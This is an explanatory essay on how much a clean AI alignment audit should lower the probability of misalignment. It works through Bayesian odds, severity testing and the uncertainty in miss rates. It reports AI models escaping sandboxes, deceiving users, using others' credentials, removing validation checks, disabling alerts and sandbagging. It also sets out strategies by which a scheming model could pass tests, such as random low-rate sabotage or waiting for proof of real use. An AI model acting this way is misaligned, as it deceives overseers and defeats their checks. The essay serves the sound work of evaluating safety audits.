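# How much a clean alignment audit should change our minds: a Bayesian reading

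## What an alignment audit does and what a clean result reports

An alignment audit is a systematic search, usually before release, for unintended goals or harmful tendencies in an AI model. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI audit their own models, invite outside groups to run further tests, and publish the results in a system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model. The result is often clean, meaning that the auditors found no serious sign of misalignment. A misaligned model, in the broad sense, has goals or dispositions that lead it to act against its developer's intentions. How much a clean result should change our estimate of the probability that a model is misaligned depends heavily on how the auditors searched.

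Suppose two models, A and B, receive identical reports that no serious misalignment was found. The methods used on A would expose 95 out of 100 faulty models, while those used on B would expose only 5. Someone who reads only the reports cannot see this difference. The report on A is strong evidence that it has no serious misalignment, because a faulty model would rarely have received that report. The report on B is weak evidence, because B would very probably have received it whether or not anything was wrong.

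### How an audit runs

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes alignment audits as investigations into whether a model pursues hidden objectives, and uses *King Lear* to explain why they are needed. Lear divides his kingdom by asking his daughters how much they love him. Two of them understand the test and flatter him, and the honest one loses her share. A model that understood how its developer grades it could likewise behave well for the wrong reasons, so auditors want to know both whether a model behaves well and why.

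Other AI models do most of the work in a present-day audit. People first write scenarios, which are short instructions to a model that plays the auditor. In one scenario, the audited model might find private information that could clear someone of blame; in another, it might be able to call a second model that lacks safety limits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an open-source auditing tool with 181 such instructions. It recommends testing drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even those models behave well, the scenario may give no real opportunity to misbehave, and a good score on it would mean very little.

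The auditor model then writes the audited model's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents the output of any tools the audited model calls. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's in-house method, the auditor can also write the opening words of the audited model's reply, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. That audit consists of 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In Petri, a separate classifier checks each of the auditor's moves for realism and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the audited model sees them.

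The judges are also AI models. For the Petri results, two auditor models each ran all 181 scenarios once, giving 362 transcripts per audited model. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores. The scores run from 0 to 1 on traits such as deceiving the user or taking drastic steps that nobody requested. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a model room to show the trait. Adding scenarios that tempt a model to lie, for example, could raise its average score for lying even if the model didn't change.

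Many published findings are therefore comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 and less than in Claude Mythos 5. A model can be better aligned than earlier ones and still pose more risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it acts badly. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best-aligned release "by a significant margin" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

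People then read transcripts, especially where the scores look odd. Anthropic's researchers learned from transcripts that Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored high for deceiving users because it took steps nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. After the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for drastic unrequested action. The transcripts suggested that some of these models had missed the opportunity for such action, or passed it over, because it now came later in the conversation, surrounded by mundane material. A low score of this kind is weak evidence about what a model would do with an opportunity it noticed.

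Some audits also examine the model's internals or its training data. Interpretability tools translate parts of a network's internal computation into concepts that people can read. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model used these tools to review the audit transcripts, and a judge scored its findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected some state to a concrete choice the model made, and 43% of transcripts reached that score for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also drew on a review of training data and on monitoring of the model at work inside the company. Outside groups run their own tests as well. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all examined the model underlying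 Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### OpenAI's three approaches

In an account of alignment measurement from late 2026, OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. It describes three partial substitutes, distinguished by where the evidence comes from: fixed tests for known faults, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

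Fixed tests check for a fault that someone has already seen. OpenAI's staff build tasks around the fault, set criteria for passing, and run the same tasks on each new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the tests cover agents that get around explicit prohibitions, hide the obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A clean result is good evidence that a familiar fault has not come back in a familiar form, but much weaker evidence about a fault that nobody has thought of. An environment that looked real to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests while showing more signs of recognising them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considered this a decline because he expects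 tests to become more misleading over time, which would make an unchanged score weaker evidence.

Observation covers situations that no test designer chose. During training, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and it also monitors the work that models do for its own researchers. One agent, for example, disabled security alerts because it had read an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to monitoring notifications, a mistake that a test designer would probably not have anticipated. But the monitors miss things, a rare fault may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. The work of OpenAI's researchers may also differ from what customers ask for. To compare models on equal terms, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has several models continue from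 the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the code and a record of the original calls. Inconsistencies in these responses can reveal to the model that the setting is artificial.

The auditing agents look for faults that are too rare to show up in ordinary traffic or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI gives them a large amount of computing power and lets them alter a task, watch the response, and adjust the next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that stood in the way, trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can turn a confirmed finding into a new fixed test. The company says it plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence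 in its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI argues that the approaches together give stronger evidence than any one alone. That seems right, since an auditing agent's pressure may reveal a fault too rare for observation to catch. But the gain is smaller where the approaches share a weakness. OpenAI says, for example, that fixed tests and simulated conversations are both less reliable when a model recognises that the setting is artificial.

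### Three claims behind one report

"No serious misalignment found" can mean that the auditors found nothing serious, that there was nothing serious to find in the situations they tried, or that the model is aligned. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs more evidence.

When auditors say they found nothing serious, they are describing the record of their search. Anyone with access to the transcripts could check that claim, but it depends on what counts as serious, and real records usually contain some problems. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic also reports that the model worked around safety classifiers and launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.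 Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task rather than any goal of the model's own. The result is therefore clean for the serious faults Anthropic listed, but not for lesser ones.

The wording of an audit report can hide the inference from what auditors observed to what the model is like. When Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it wrote that "No model we tested was egregiously misaligned", and then that all of them had shown concerning behaviour in simulated tests. The first statement is about the models, but the evidence for it came largely from those simulations, with some reassurance from the models' earlier public use.

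Even a blank record doesn't mean there was nothing to find in the audited situations. A judge model can misread a transcript, and the reasoning behind a harmless-looking act may never appear in the text. A model can also respond differently to the same scenario on different runs. If it misbehaves once in a hundred runs and the auditors run the scenario twice, they will most likely see nothing. Larger and more targeted searches make such misses less likely. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These results are informative about sandbox escapes under those conditions, and because the rate was above zero, we know the test could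 detect the behaviour.

Calling the model aligned makes a claim about situations that nobody tried, including ones where the stakes are real and the model has no reason to suspect a test. OpenAI wrote in a 9 September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It was bolder in its publicity, which promoted the same model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". Yet OpenAI conceded in the card, as Transformer reported, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's auditors were therefore close to the position of model B's auditors on covert sandbagging, and should have expected a clean result whether or not the model was sandbagging.

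A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger a model poses and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes the audit from the conclusion it supports. Its contents list four grounds for thinking that Anthropic has not missed severe misalignment across many situations, and the alignment assessment is only one of them. The others concern experience with earlier models and how Anthropic trains its models, so they bear on how likely misalignment was before the audit began.

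### The vocabulary of updating

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains 100 models by the same method, and ten of them share the fault of telling users that a task is finished when it isn't. Auditors who don't know which ten are faulty examine all 100.

Before the audit, the chance that any given model has the fault is 10 in 100. This is the prior probability of misalignment. Odds express it as a ratio, the chance that the model is faulty divided by the chance that it is not, which here is 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Odds are convenient because updating them on evidence takes only multiplication.

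Now suppose the auditors flag eight of the ten faulty models. The audit's detection power for this fault is then 80%, and its miss rate, the chance that a faulty model gets a clean result, is 20%. The auditors also flag nine of the 90 sound models, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. The models they did not flag have clean results, and the share of these that are faulty is the posterior, the probability of misalignment given a clean result.

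A real developer has one model rather than a batch of 100 to count, so its prior is a judgement based on things like the training method and the record of earlier models. Careful people can differ about that prior, and can therefore reach different posteriors from the same clean report without making a mistake. Detection power is also hard to estimate. An audit of a new model cannot reveal it, because nobody knows independently whether the model was faulty. Researchers instead estimate it by planting a known fault and asking others to look for it, as Anthropic did in its 2025 auditing game. The estimate holds only for that kind of fault, since an audit that catches most false reports of finished work may catch almost no covert sandbagging.

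How much a clean result should change our minds depends partly on the false-alarm rate, which is easy to overlook when no alarm went off. Suppose model B's auditors, who expose only 5 in 100 faulty models, also flag 5 in 100 sound ones. A sound model and a faulty one then have the same chance of a clean report, 95 in 100, so B's report should change nobody's mind. With the same false-alarm rate, model A's auditors would pass 95 in 100 sound models and only 5 in 100 faulty ones.

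## How to calculate the weight of a clean result

In the example of 100 models, ten of them faulty, two faulty models and 81 sound ones got clean results from the audit. The odds that a model with a clean result is faulty are therefore 2 to 81. That is a probability of 2 in 83, or 2.4%, down from 10% before the audit.

### The odds formula

We can reach the same figure without counting models. The prior odds that a model is faulty are 10 to 90. Since 20% of faulty models and 90% of sound ones came out clean, we multiply 10 by 0.2 and 90 by 0.9, which gives odds of 2 to 81.

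For the general rule, let M be the claim that a model is misaligned in some stated way, A the claim that it is not, and C a clean result. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each claim in light of the result:

P(M given C) = P(M) × P(C given M) / P(C)

P(A given C) = P(A) × P(C given A) / P(C)

P(C), the overall chance of a clean result, appears in both lines, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

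P(M given C) / P(A given C) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(C given M) / P(C given A)]

This is the odds form of the theorem: the posterior odds of misalignment equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A misaligned model gets a clean result only when the audit misses it, and an aligned model gets one unless the audit raises a false alarm. So:

likelihood ratio = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

To convert the odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus the odds. The last three columns of the table give the probability of misalignment after a clean result, for audits with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

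| Detection power | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.8% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 1% |

A prior of 10%, for example, means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A clean result from an audit with 80% power multiplies those odds by 0.21, which gives 0.023, or a probability of 2.3%. A clean result from an audit with 20% power lowers the probability only to 8.6%, and few people would act differently at 8.6% than at 10%.

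The prior still matters a good deal after a fairly good audit. Someone who put the chance of misalignment at 50% and then sees a clean result from an audit with 80% power should still put it at 17%, which is higher than the 10% a less worried colleague started with.

### The power needed to reach a target

A developer can rearrange the formula to find how good an audit has to be for a clean result to bring the probability of misalignment down to an acceptable level. The developer divides the target odds by the prior odds to get the required likelihood ratio, then multiplies that ratio by one minus the false-alarm rate to get the highest tolerable miss rate.

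Lowering the probability that a model is faulty from 10% to 0.1% means moving the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 999, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1/111, or about 0.009. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit can miss no more than 0.86% of faulty models, so it needs a power of about 99.1%. Smaller reductions require less power. Going from 10% to 5% requires 55%, and going from 10% to 1% requires about 91%.

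Detection power is a slightly misleading scale for the weight of a clean result, which depends on how often the audit misses misalignment. Raising power from 80% to 99% cuts misses by a factor of 20, from 20 in 100 to 1 in 100. Eliminating false alarms would barely help, since the audit would still need 99.1% power to lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.1%.

### Why false alarms make a clean result weaker

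At a fixed detection power, a clean result carries less weight as false alarms become more common, even though the audit may seem stricter. A clean result counts in a model's favour only because sound models get one more often than faulty models do. False alarms reduce that difference by making sound models pass less often.

Suppose we audit 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty, and the audit has 80% power. Twenty faulty models will come out clean, whatever the false-alarm rate is. If that rate is 5%, 855 sound models will also come out clean, so 2.3% of the clean models are faulty. If it is 50%, only 450 sound models will come out clean, and the faulty share rises to 4.3%. At 80%, 180 sound models will come out clean, and the faulty share is 20 in 200, or 10%, the same as before the audit. If the false-alarm rate is above 80%, a clean result should raise our estimate of the chance that a model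 is faulty.

*Fixed power* matters here because auditors can usually trade one error for the other. If they flag models at a lower level of suspicion, they catch more misaligned models but also flag more aligned ones. Suppose this moves an audit from 80% power and 5% false alarms to 95% power and 30% false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a clean result falls from 0.21 to 0.07, so a clean result becomes stronger evidence of alignment, even though false alarms are six times as common. An alarm, however, becomes weaker evidence of misalignment. If the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, an alarm from the original audit raises it to 64%, while an alarm from the more sensitive audit raises it only to 26%.

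Auditors also accept a higher risk of misses in return for fewer false alarms when they explain away a worrying transcript. For example, Anthropic judged that some of Mythos 5.1's unauthorised actions served the user's task. Such judgements remove false alarms if they are right, but add misses if they are wrong.

A clean result is weak evidence if the audit often misses real problems, even if it never raises false alarms. *CleanScore* (2026) describes audits that check whether a model has an undeserved advantage on a benchmark's published questions, and calls its decision rule a strict filter against false claims but a weak detector. With 200 audited questions and 200 controls, the rule detected a planted ten-point advantage 13% of the time on one benchmark and 36% on another. Even with no false alarms, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.87 on the first benchmark and 0.64 on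 the second.

Both error rates matter in a calculation from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose the worry is that a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, when an acceptable model would do so for 1 in 2,000. The worse model would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and the acceptable model 77% of the time. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a ratio of about 0.77, so a clean run of 520 prompts would lower a 10% probability that the model is the worse one to about 8%. If both harm rates were lower, the same clean run would be weaker evidence.

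### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

According to a familiar saying, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, it would make every clean audit worthless.

The saying gets some of its authority from medicine, where it corrects a real mistake. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many such trials were too small to reliably detect a real difference. They cite a review of 71 such trials, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. In another example, which compared two treatments for bleeding veins, the researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally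 effective. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if that difference was real.

By convention, a trial of two equally good treatments has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference by luck. If the trial also has only a 5% chance of detecting a real difference, its negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the researchers, like Model B's auditors, have learned nothing about what they were testing for.

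Another of their examples falls between the extremes. Pooling 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five of the trials were significant individually. If we treat 5 in 24 as a rough estimate of each trial's power, a negative trial had a ratio of about 0.83, close to the 20% row of the table, and so was slight evidence against the drugs. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to appreciate the treatment's value because most of the trials were not significant.

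Altman and Bland advise asking how large an effect the data still allow. In a 2004 letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, they criticised a trial's conclusion that an operation for ear infections was ineffective, because the results were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. An audit report could likewise state how often a model might misbehave without the auditors having noticed.

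As a statement about probability, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. Econlib quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Our probability of misalignment before an audit is the average of the probabilities we would hold after an alarm and after a clean result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one of those probabilities is above the average, the other must be below it. With a prior of 10%, 80% power and 5% false alarms, an alarm has a 12.5% chance of occurring and would raise the probability to 64%. A clean result has an 87.5% chance and would lower it to 2.3%. The weighted average is 10%, the same as the prior. Anyone who would treat an alarm as evidence of misalignment must therefore treat a clean result as some evidence against it.

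The proof doesn't show how strong that evidence is. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, addressed this question using the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. He applied the law to the fossil record. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But it may be extremely weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those fossils.

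Suppose searchers have a 1% chance of finding an apparent intermediate if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.1% chance if they do not. Finding one would multiply the odds of common ancestry by ten, while finding none would multiply them by 0.99/0.999, which lowers them by less than 1%. The evidence from an alignment audit can be similarly lopsided. Auditors learn something important if they catch a model in an elaborate deception, but they learn almost nothing from not seeing one if such deceptions rarely show up in audits.

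Logic textbooks treat a related argument, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy. The standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that such arguments are often legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, illustrate the Bayesian account with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has observed a toxic effect. The argument's strength depends on how likely the tests are to reveal toxicity in a toxic drug, how likely they are to clear a safe one, and how likely the drug was to be toxic before testing. For an audit, these correspond to its detection power, one minus its false-alarm rate, and the prior probability of misalignment.

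This is also why an alarm usually persuades more than a clean result. If we start from even odds, an alarm is stronger evidence whenever the test beats chance and is better at clearing aligned models than at catching misaligned ones. For example, if a test catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones, an alarm raises the probability that the model is misaligned from 50% to 94%, while a clean result raises the probability that it is aligned from 50% to 83%.

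People seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 people to rate how convincing various arguments were on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53 and arguments from negative evidence 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered much more, with averages of 5.58 for the more reliable sources and 3.21 for the less reliable ones. These ratings describe how people judge arguments and can't settle how they should. But the paper also gives an example that is hard to dispute. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, we can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. An omission from a less complete record would be weaker evidence.

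The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly right when the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is when an audit flags faulty models hardly more often than sound ones. OpenAI described such a case when it admitted that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra. The saying is badly wrong when the audit would almost certainly have flagged a faulty model. Altman and Bland also doubted that a lack of clear evidence justifies inaction on a possible threat to public health, and that point holds whatever the likelihood ratio. A clean audit might likewise lower the probability of misalignment to 0.6% and still leave it too high, if the model could do enough damage.

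### Judging the audit by its severity

The formula needs a prior, and some philosophers and statisticians would rather do without one. Deborah Mayo has developed the best-known alternative, in which evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) requires that the data agree with the claim and that the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. Severity measures "how well probed" a claim is, which Mayo and Spanos distinguish from how probable it is. For example, a very high exam score is good evidence that a student knows the material if a student who didn't know it would almost never score so high, and we can judge this without knowing what share of students had prepared.

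A negative result can rule out a large excess while giving very little evidence against a small one, as Mayo and Spanos show with an example. Ms Rosy has 100 measurements of a quantity and wants to know whether its true average exceeds 12. Her test raises an alarm if the sample average is above 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so there is no alarm, and she concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would turn up only 16% of the time, so her conclusion has a severity of 0.16. The claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997, because a true average above 13 would almost certainly have produced a higher sample average.

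If an audit reports only "flagged" or "clean", the severity with which the claim of alignment passes is the audit's detection power. If the audit yields a score, severity can be calculated more precisely from that score. Mayo and Spanos give an example in which two sample averages, 12.39 and 12.1, both fall below the alarm line. The claim that the true average is at most 12.2 passes with severity 0.17 if the sample average is 12.39, and 0.69 if it is 12.1. Likewise, a model whose worst score was just below the threshold for concern has passed less severely than one whose worst score was far below it. A Bayesian can use the same information by calculating the likelihood ratio for the actual score.

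The two approaches differ in whether they use the prior. Suppose 90% of models trained by some method are misaligned, and one of them passes an audit that catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. The claim that this model is aligned has passed with a severity of 80%, but the model is still 65% likely to be misaligned. A Bayesian would object that severity leaves out the most important fact about this model. Mayo would answer that severity is meant to measure how well the test probed for the error, not how probable the claim is. That seems a fair defence of severity, but a developer deciding whether to release the model still has to take the 90% into account.

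The likelihood ratio and severity also disagree, to a smaller extent, when an audit raises many false alarms. If an audit has 80% power but also flags 75% of sound models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which is weak evidence, yet its severity is still 80% on a literal reading of the definition. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, notes that one version of the agreement condition requires the data to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This audit just meets that requirement, since sound models pass 25% of the time and faulty ones 20%. Conventional statistical tests avoid the problem by fixing a low false-alarm rate in advance, and an alignment audit would need to do the same.

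Mayo's main complaint against Bayesian tests is that, once the data are in, the tests depend only on how probable those data were under the competing hypotheses, and not on how researchers collected or selected them. She argues that a claim can therefore count as strongly supported when nobody has tried hard to refute it. For example, auditors might keep rewriting their scenarios until a model passes, and then publish only the final round.

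A Bayesian can handle that case if the auditors disclose what they did. Suppose each round catches a faulty model 80% of the time, the rounds are independent, and the auditors allow up to ten. A faulty model then has an 89% chance of passing at least once, and a sound one is practically certain to. The evidence is that the model passed at least one of up to ten rounds, so the likelihood ratio is 0.89, compared with 0.21 for a single planned round. A reader who knows only about the last round would wrongly use 0.21. Even if the auditors publish every round, Mayo and most Bayesians would still disagree, because she thinks the plan for when to stop affects the evidence and they don't.

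van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, offer a more conciliatory reply. They agree that severity matters, but place its value in the design of a test: a severe test is one we can expect to yield strong evidence, whichever way it turns out. They measure this by the average size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that evidence counts equally whether it points towards a hypothesis or away from it. Starting from even odds and using logarithms to base ten, where a tenfold change in the odds counts as 1, an audit with 80% power and 5% false alarms scores 0.90. An audit with 20% power scores 0.14. On this view there is good reason to prefer the more severe audit before running it, and the likelihood ratio takes over once the result is in.

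Mayo is not satisfied with this, partly because comparing two hypotheses may leave out others. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", yet it hardly tests whether the figure is 90%. A clean audit could similarly favour "aligned" over "crudely misaligned" without testing for subtler faults. But the severity approach has trouble with complicated hypotheses too. The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert wrote in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that he had no idea how the principle would apply in more complex models. Ms Rosy could ask what would happen if the true average were 12.1 or 13, but misalignment has no such scale, so someone has to specify which faulty model the audit would have caught.

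### The miss rate an auditor has to supply

Both views require the auditor to know the miss rate, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio for a Bayesian and one minus the severity for Mayo. Mayo and Spanos trace this requirement to Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern statistical testing. In the 1950s he called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed merely because a reliable test had failed to reject it. He first wanted to know how likely the test was to detect an error, and he had in mind a probability of 95% or more.

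*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how much this number matters when an audit finds failures. If auditors know that they catch a fraction p of failures, they can divide the number they found by p to estimate how many there were. Suppose a system handled 90 tasks properly and the audit found two failures. Without p, the auditors know only that the true success rate is below 90 in 92, or about 98%. If p is 20%, they can estimate that there were about ten failures, which lowers the estimated success rate to 90%. This correction doesn't help when the audit finds nothing, because zero divided by any p is zero. The estimated success rate would be 100% however good the audit was, so a clean result needs the odds formula or a severity assessment instead.

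The same paper warns that p may not stay constant. In its toy model, true alignment falls as the system grows, and if detection worsens at a matching rate, the audited figure stays roughly flat. A series of equally reassuring reports on successive models could therefore hide a decline in alignment.

Formulas are a less reliable guide to power than planted effects like those in *CleanScore*. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which studies audits for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, used a standard approximation to predict how many questions such an audit would need. In all nine cases that passed its preliminary checks, the prediction was only 54% to 86% of the number required. Simulating the real test worked better and gave audits with a power of 79% to 92%. The paper concludes that a failure to find contamination can be interpreted only alongside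 figures like these.

Any estimate of the miss rate is uncertain, which limits how far a clean result can lower the probability of a fault. Suppose auditors are 95% sure that their audit catches every model with a certain fault, but allow a 5% chance that it can't detect the fault and flags faulty models no more often than sound ones. If the audit flags 5% of sound models, the average miss rate is 4.75% and the likelihood ratio is 0.05. A clean result then lowers a prior of 10% only to about 0.55%. To lower it to 0.1%, the auditors would have to be more than 99% sure that the audit can detect the fault.

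## Why the same clean result counts against some kinds of misalignment and not others

An audit's miss rate for misaligned models is nearly always an average over models with very different faults. An audit that exposes one kind of fault may miss another almost every time.

Suppose we expect 900 of 1,000 models to be aligned. Another 60 are openly misaligned, meaning they misbehave whenever they get the chance. The remaining 40 conceal their misalignment by behaving well whenever they might be in a test. The audit gives a clean result for 95% of the aligned models, 5% of the openly misaligned ones and 90% of the concealing ones.

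| Kind of model | Probability before the audit | Chance of a clean result | Clean results per 1,000 models | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 95% | 855 | 95.6% |
| Openly misaligned | 6% | 5% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Misaligned and concealing it | 4% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |

A clean result lowers the total probability of misalignment from 10% to 4.4%, but the probability of the concealing kind stays at about 4%. Its share of the total therefore rises from 40% to 92%.

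The odds formula gives the same total if we use the average miss rate, weighted by how common each kind is among misaligned models. That average is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90% = 39%, and dividing it by 95% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.41. But this figure averages a ratio of 0.05 for open misalignment and 0.95 for concealed misalignment, so a clean result should barely reassure someone who is mainly worried about concealment.

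The average also depends on the priors. Suppose two people agree that the chance of misalignment is 10% and on how well the audit detects each kind. One attributes 9 of those 10 percentage points to open misalignment, and the other attributes 9 to concealed misalignment. After a clean result, the first should put the chance of misalignment at 1.6% and the second at 8.7%. Real audits also detect some faults better than others. For example, Anthropic found that interpretability tools helped its auditing agent mainly on the easier targets.

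Miss rates can also differ without any concealment. Ms Rosy's test could rule out a large excess but not a small one, and a looser version of the rule in *CleanScore* has a similar limit. With 200 audited questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that version detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time and a five-point advantage about half the time.

### How a model's strategy changes the miss rate

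*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which the fault stays the same and only the model's strategy changes. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. Once released, the assistant will do 10,000 tasks. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and an aligned assistant always passes.

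If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on a random 1% of tasks, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000. A clean result then lowers the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can always tell a test from real use, and writes insecure code only in real use, it is certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds remain even.

An assistant that plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use falls between these extremes. It has to choose one rate of sabotage for both, and a higher rate would achieve more after release but make it more likely to be caught in testing. If it cares only about the amount of insecure code it gets into use, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing, and a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%. After release, it would sabotage ten tasks on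 average. The tests are still useful here because they catch most such assistants and force the rest to sabotage less.

That restraint depends on the model's goal. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a scheming model, which deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures and needs to cause only one catastrophe. Redwood suggests that a developer could probably afford to test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet in use. Suppose that means 1,000 tests and a million real inputs. A model that acts on a random 1 input in 100,000 would have a 99% chance of passing every test, without having to recognise any of them as tests, and would be almost certain to act at least once after release. This strategy fails if the model will have only a few chances to do serious harm, because it would then probably pass up all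 of them.

A model might also wait for proof that it is in real use before it misbehaves. Redwood's example is a model that acts only when its context contains things a tester would struggle to fake, such as research papers written after its release. Kovařík and colleagues show that if real use is likely to provide such proof, a misaligned model can behave well in every ambiguous situation and wait, so tests that look ambiguous will never catch it. If real use seldom provides such proof, a model that waits would miss too many chances to misbehave, so it may act when it is unsure and can be caught.

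Redwood Research uses Bayes factors, which are the inverse of the likelihood ratios used here. It wants a clean result to be about 20 times as probable from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.05. It thinks this kind of testing might achieve a factor of 2, and that even 10 would be very hard. With Redwood's illustrative prior of 20%, a factor of 20 would lower the probability of scheming to 1.2%, while a factor of 2 would lower it only to 11%. The estimate of 2 is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Redwood gives specific reasons for it. A developer who wants to claim a factor of 20 would need to explain why the strategies a scheming model could use to pass the tests would usually fail.

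### When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour

If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible audit result, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

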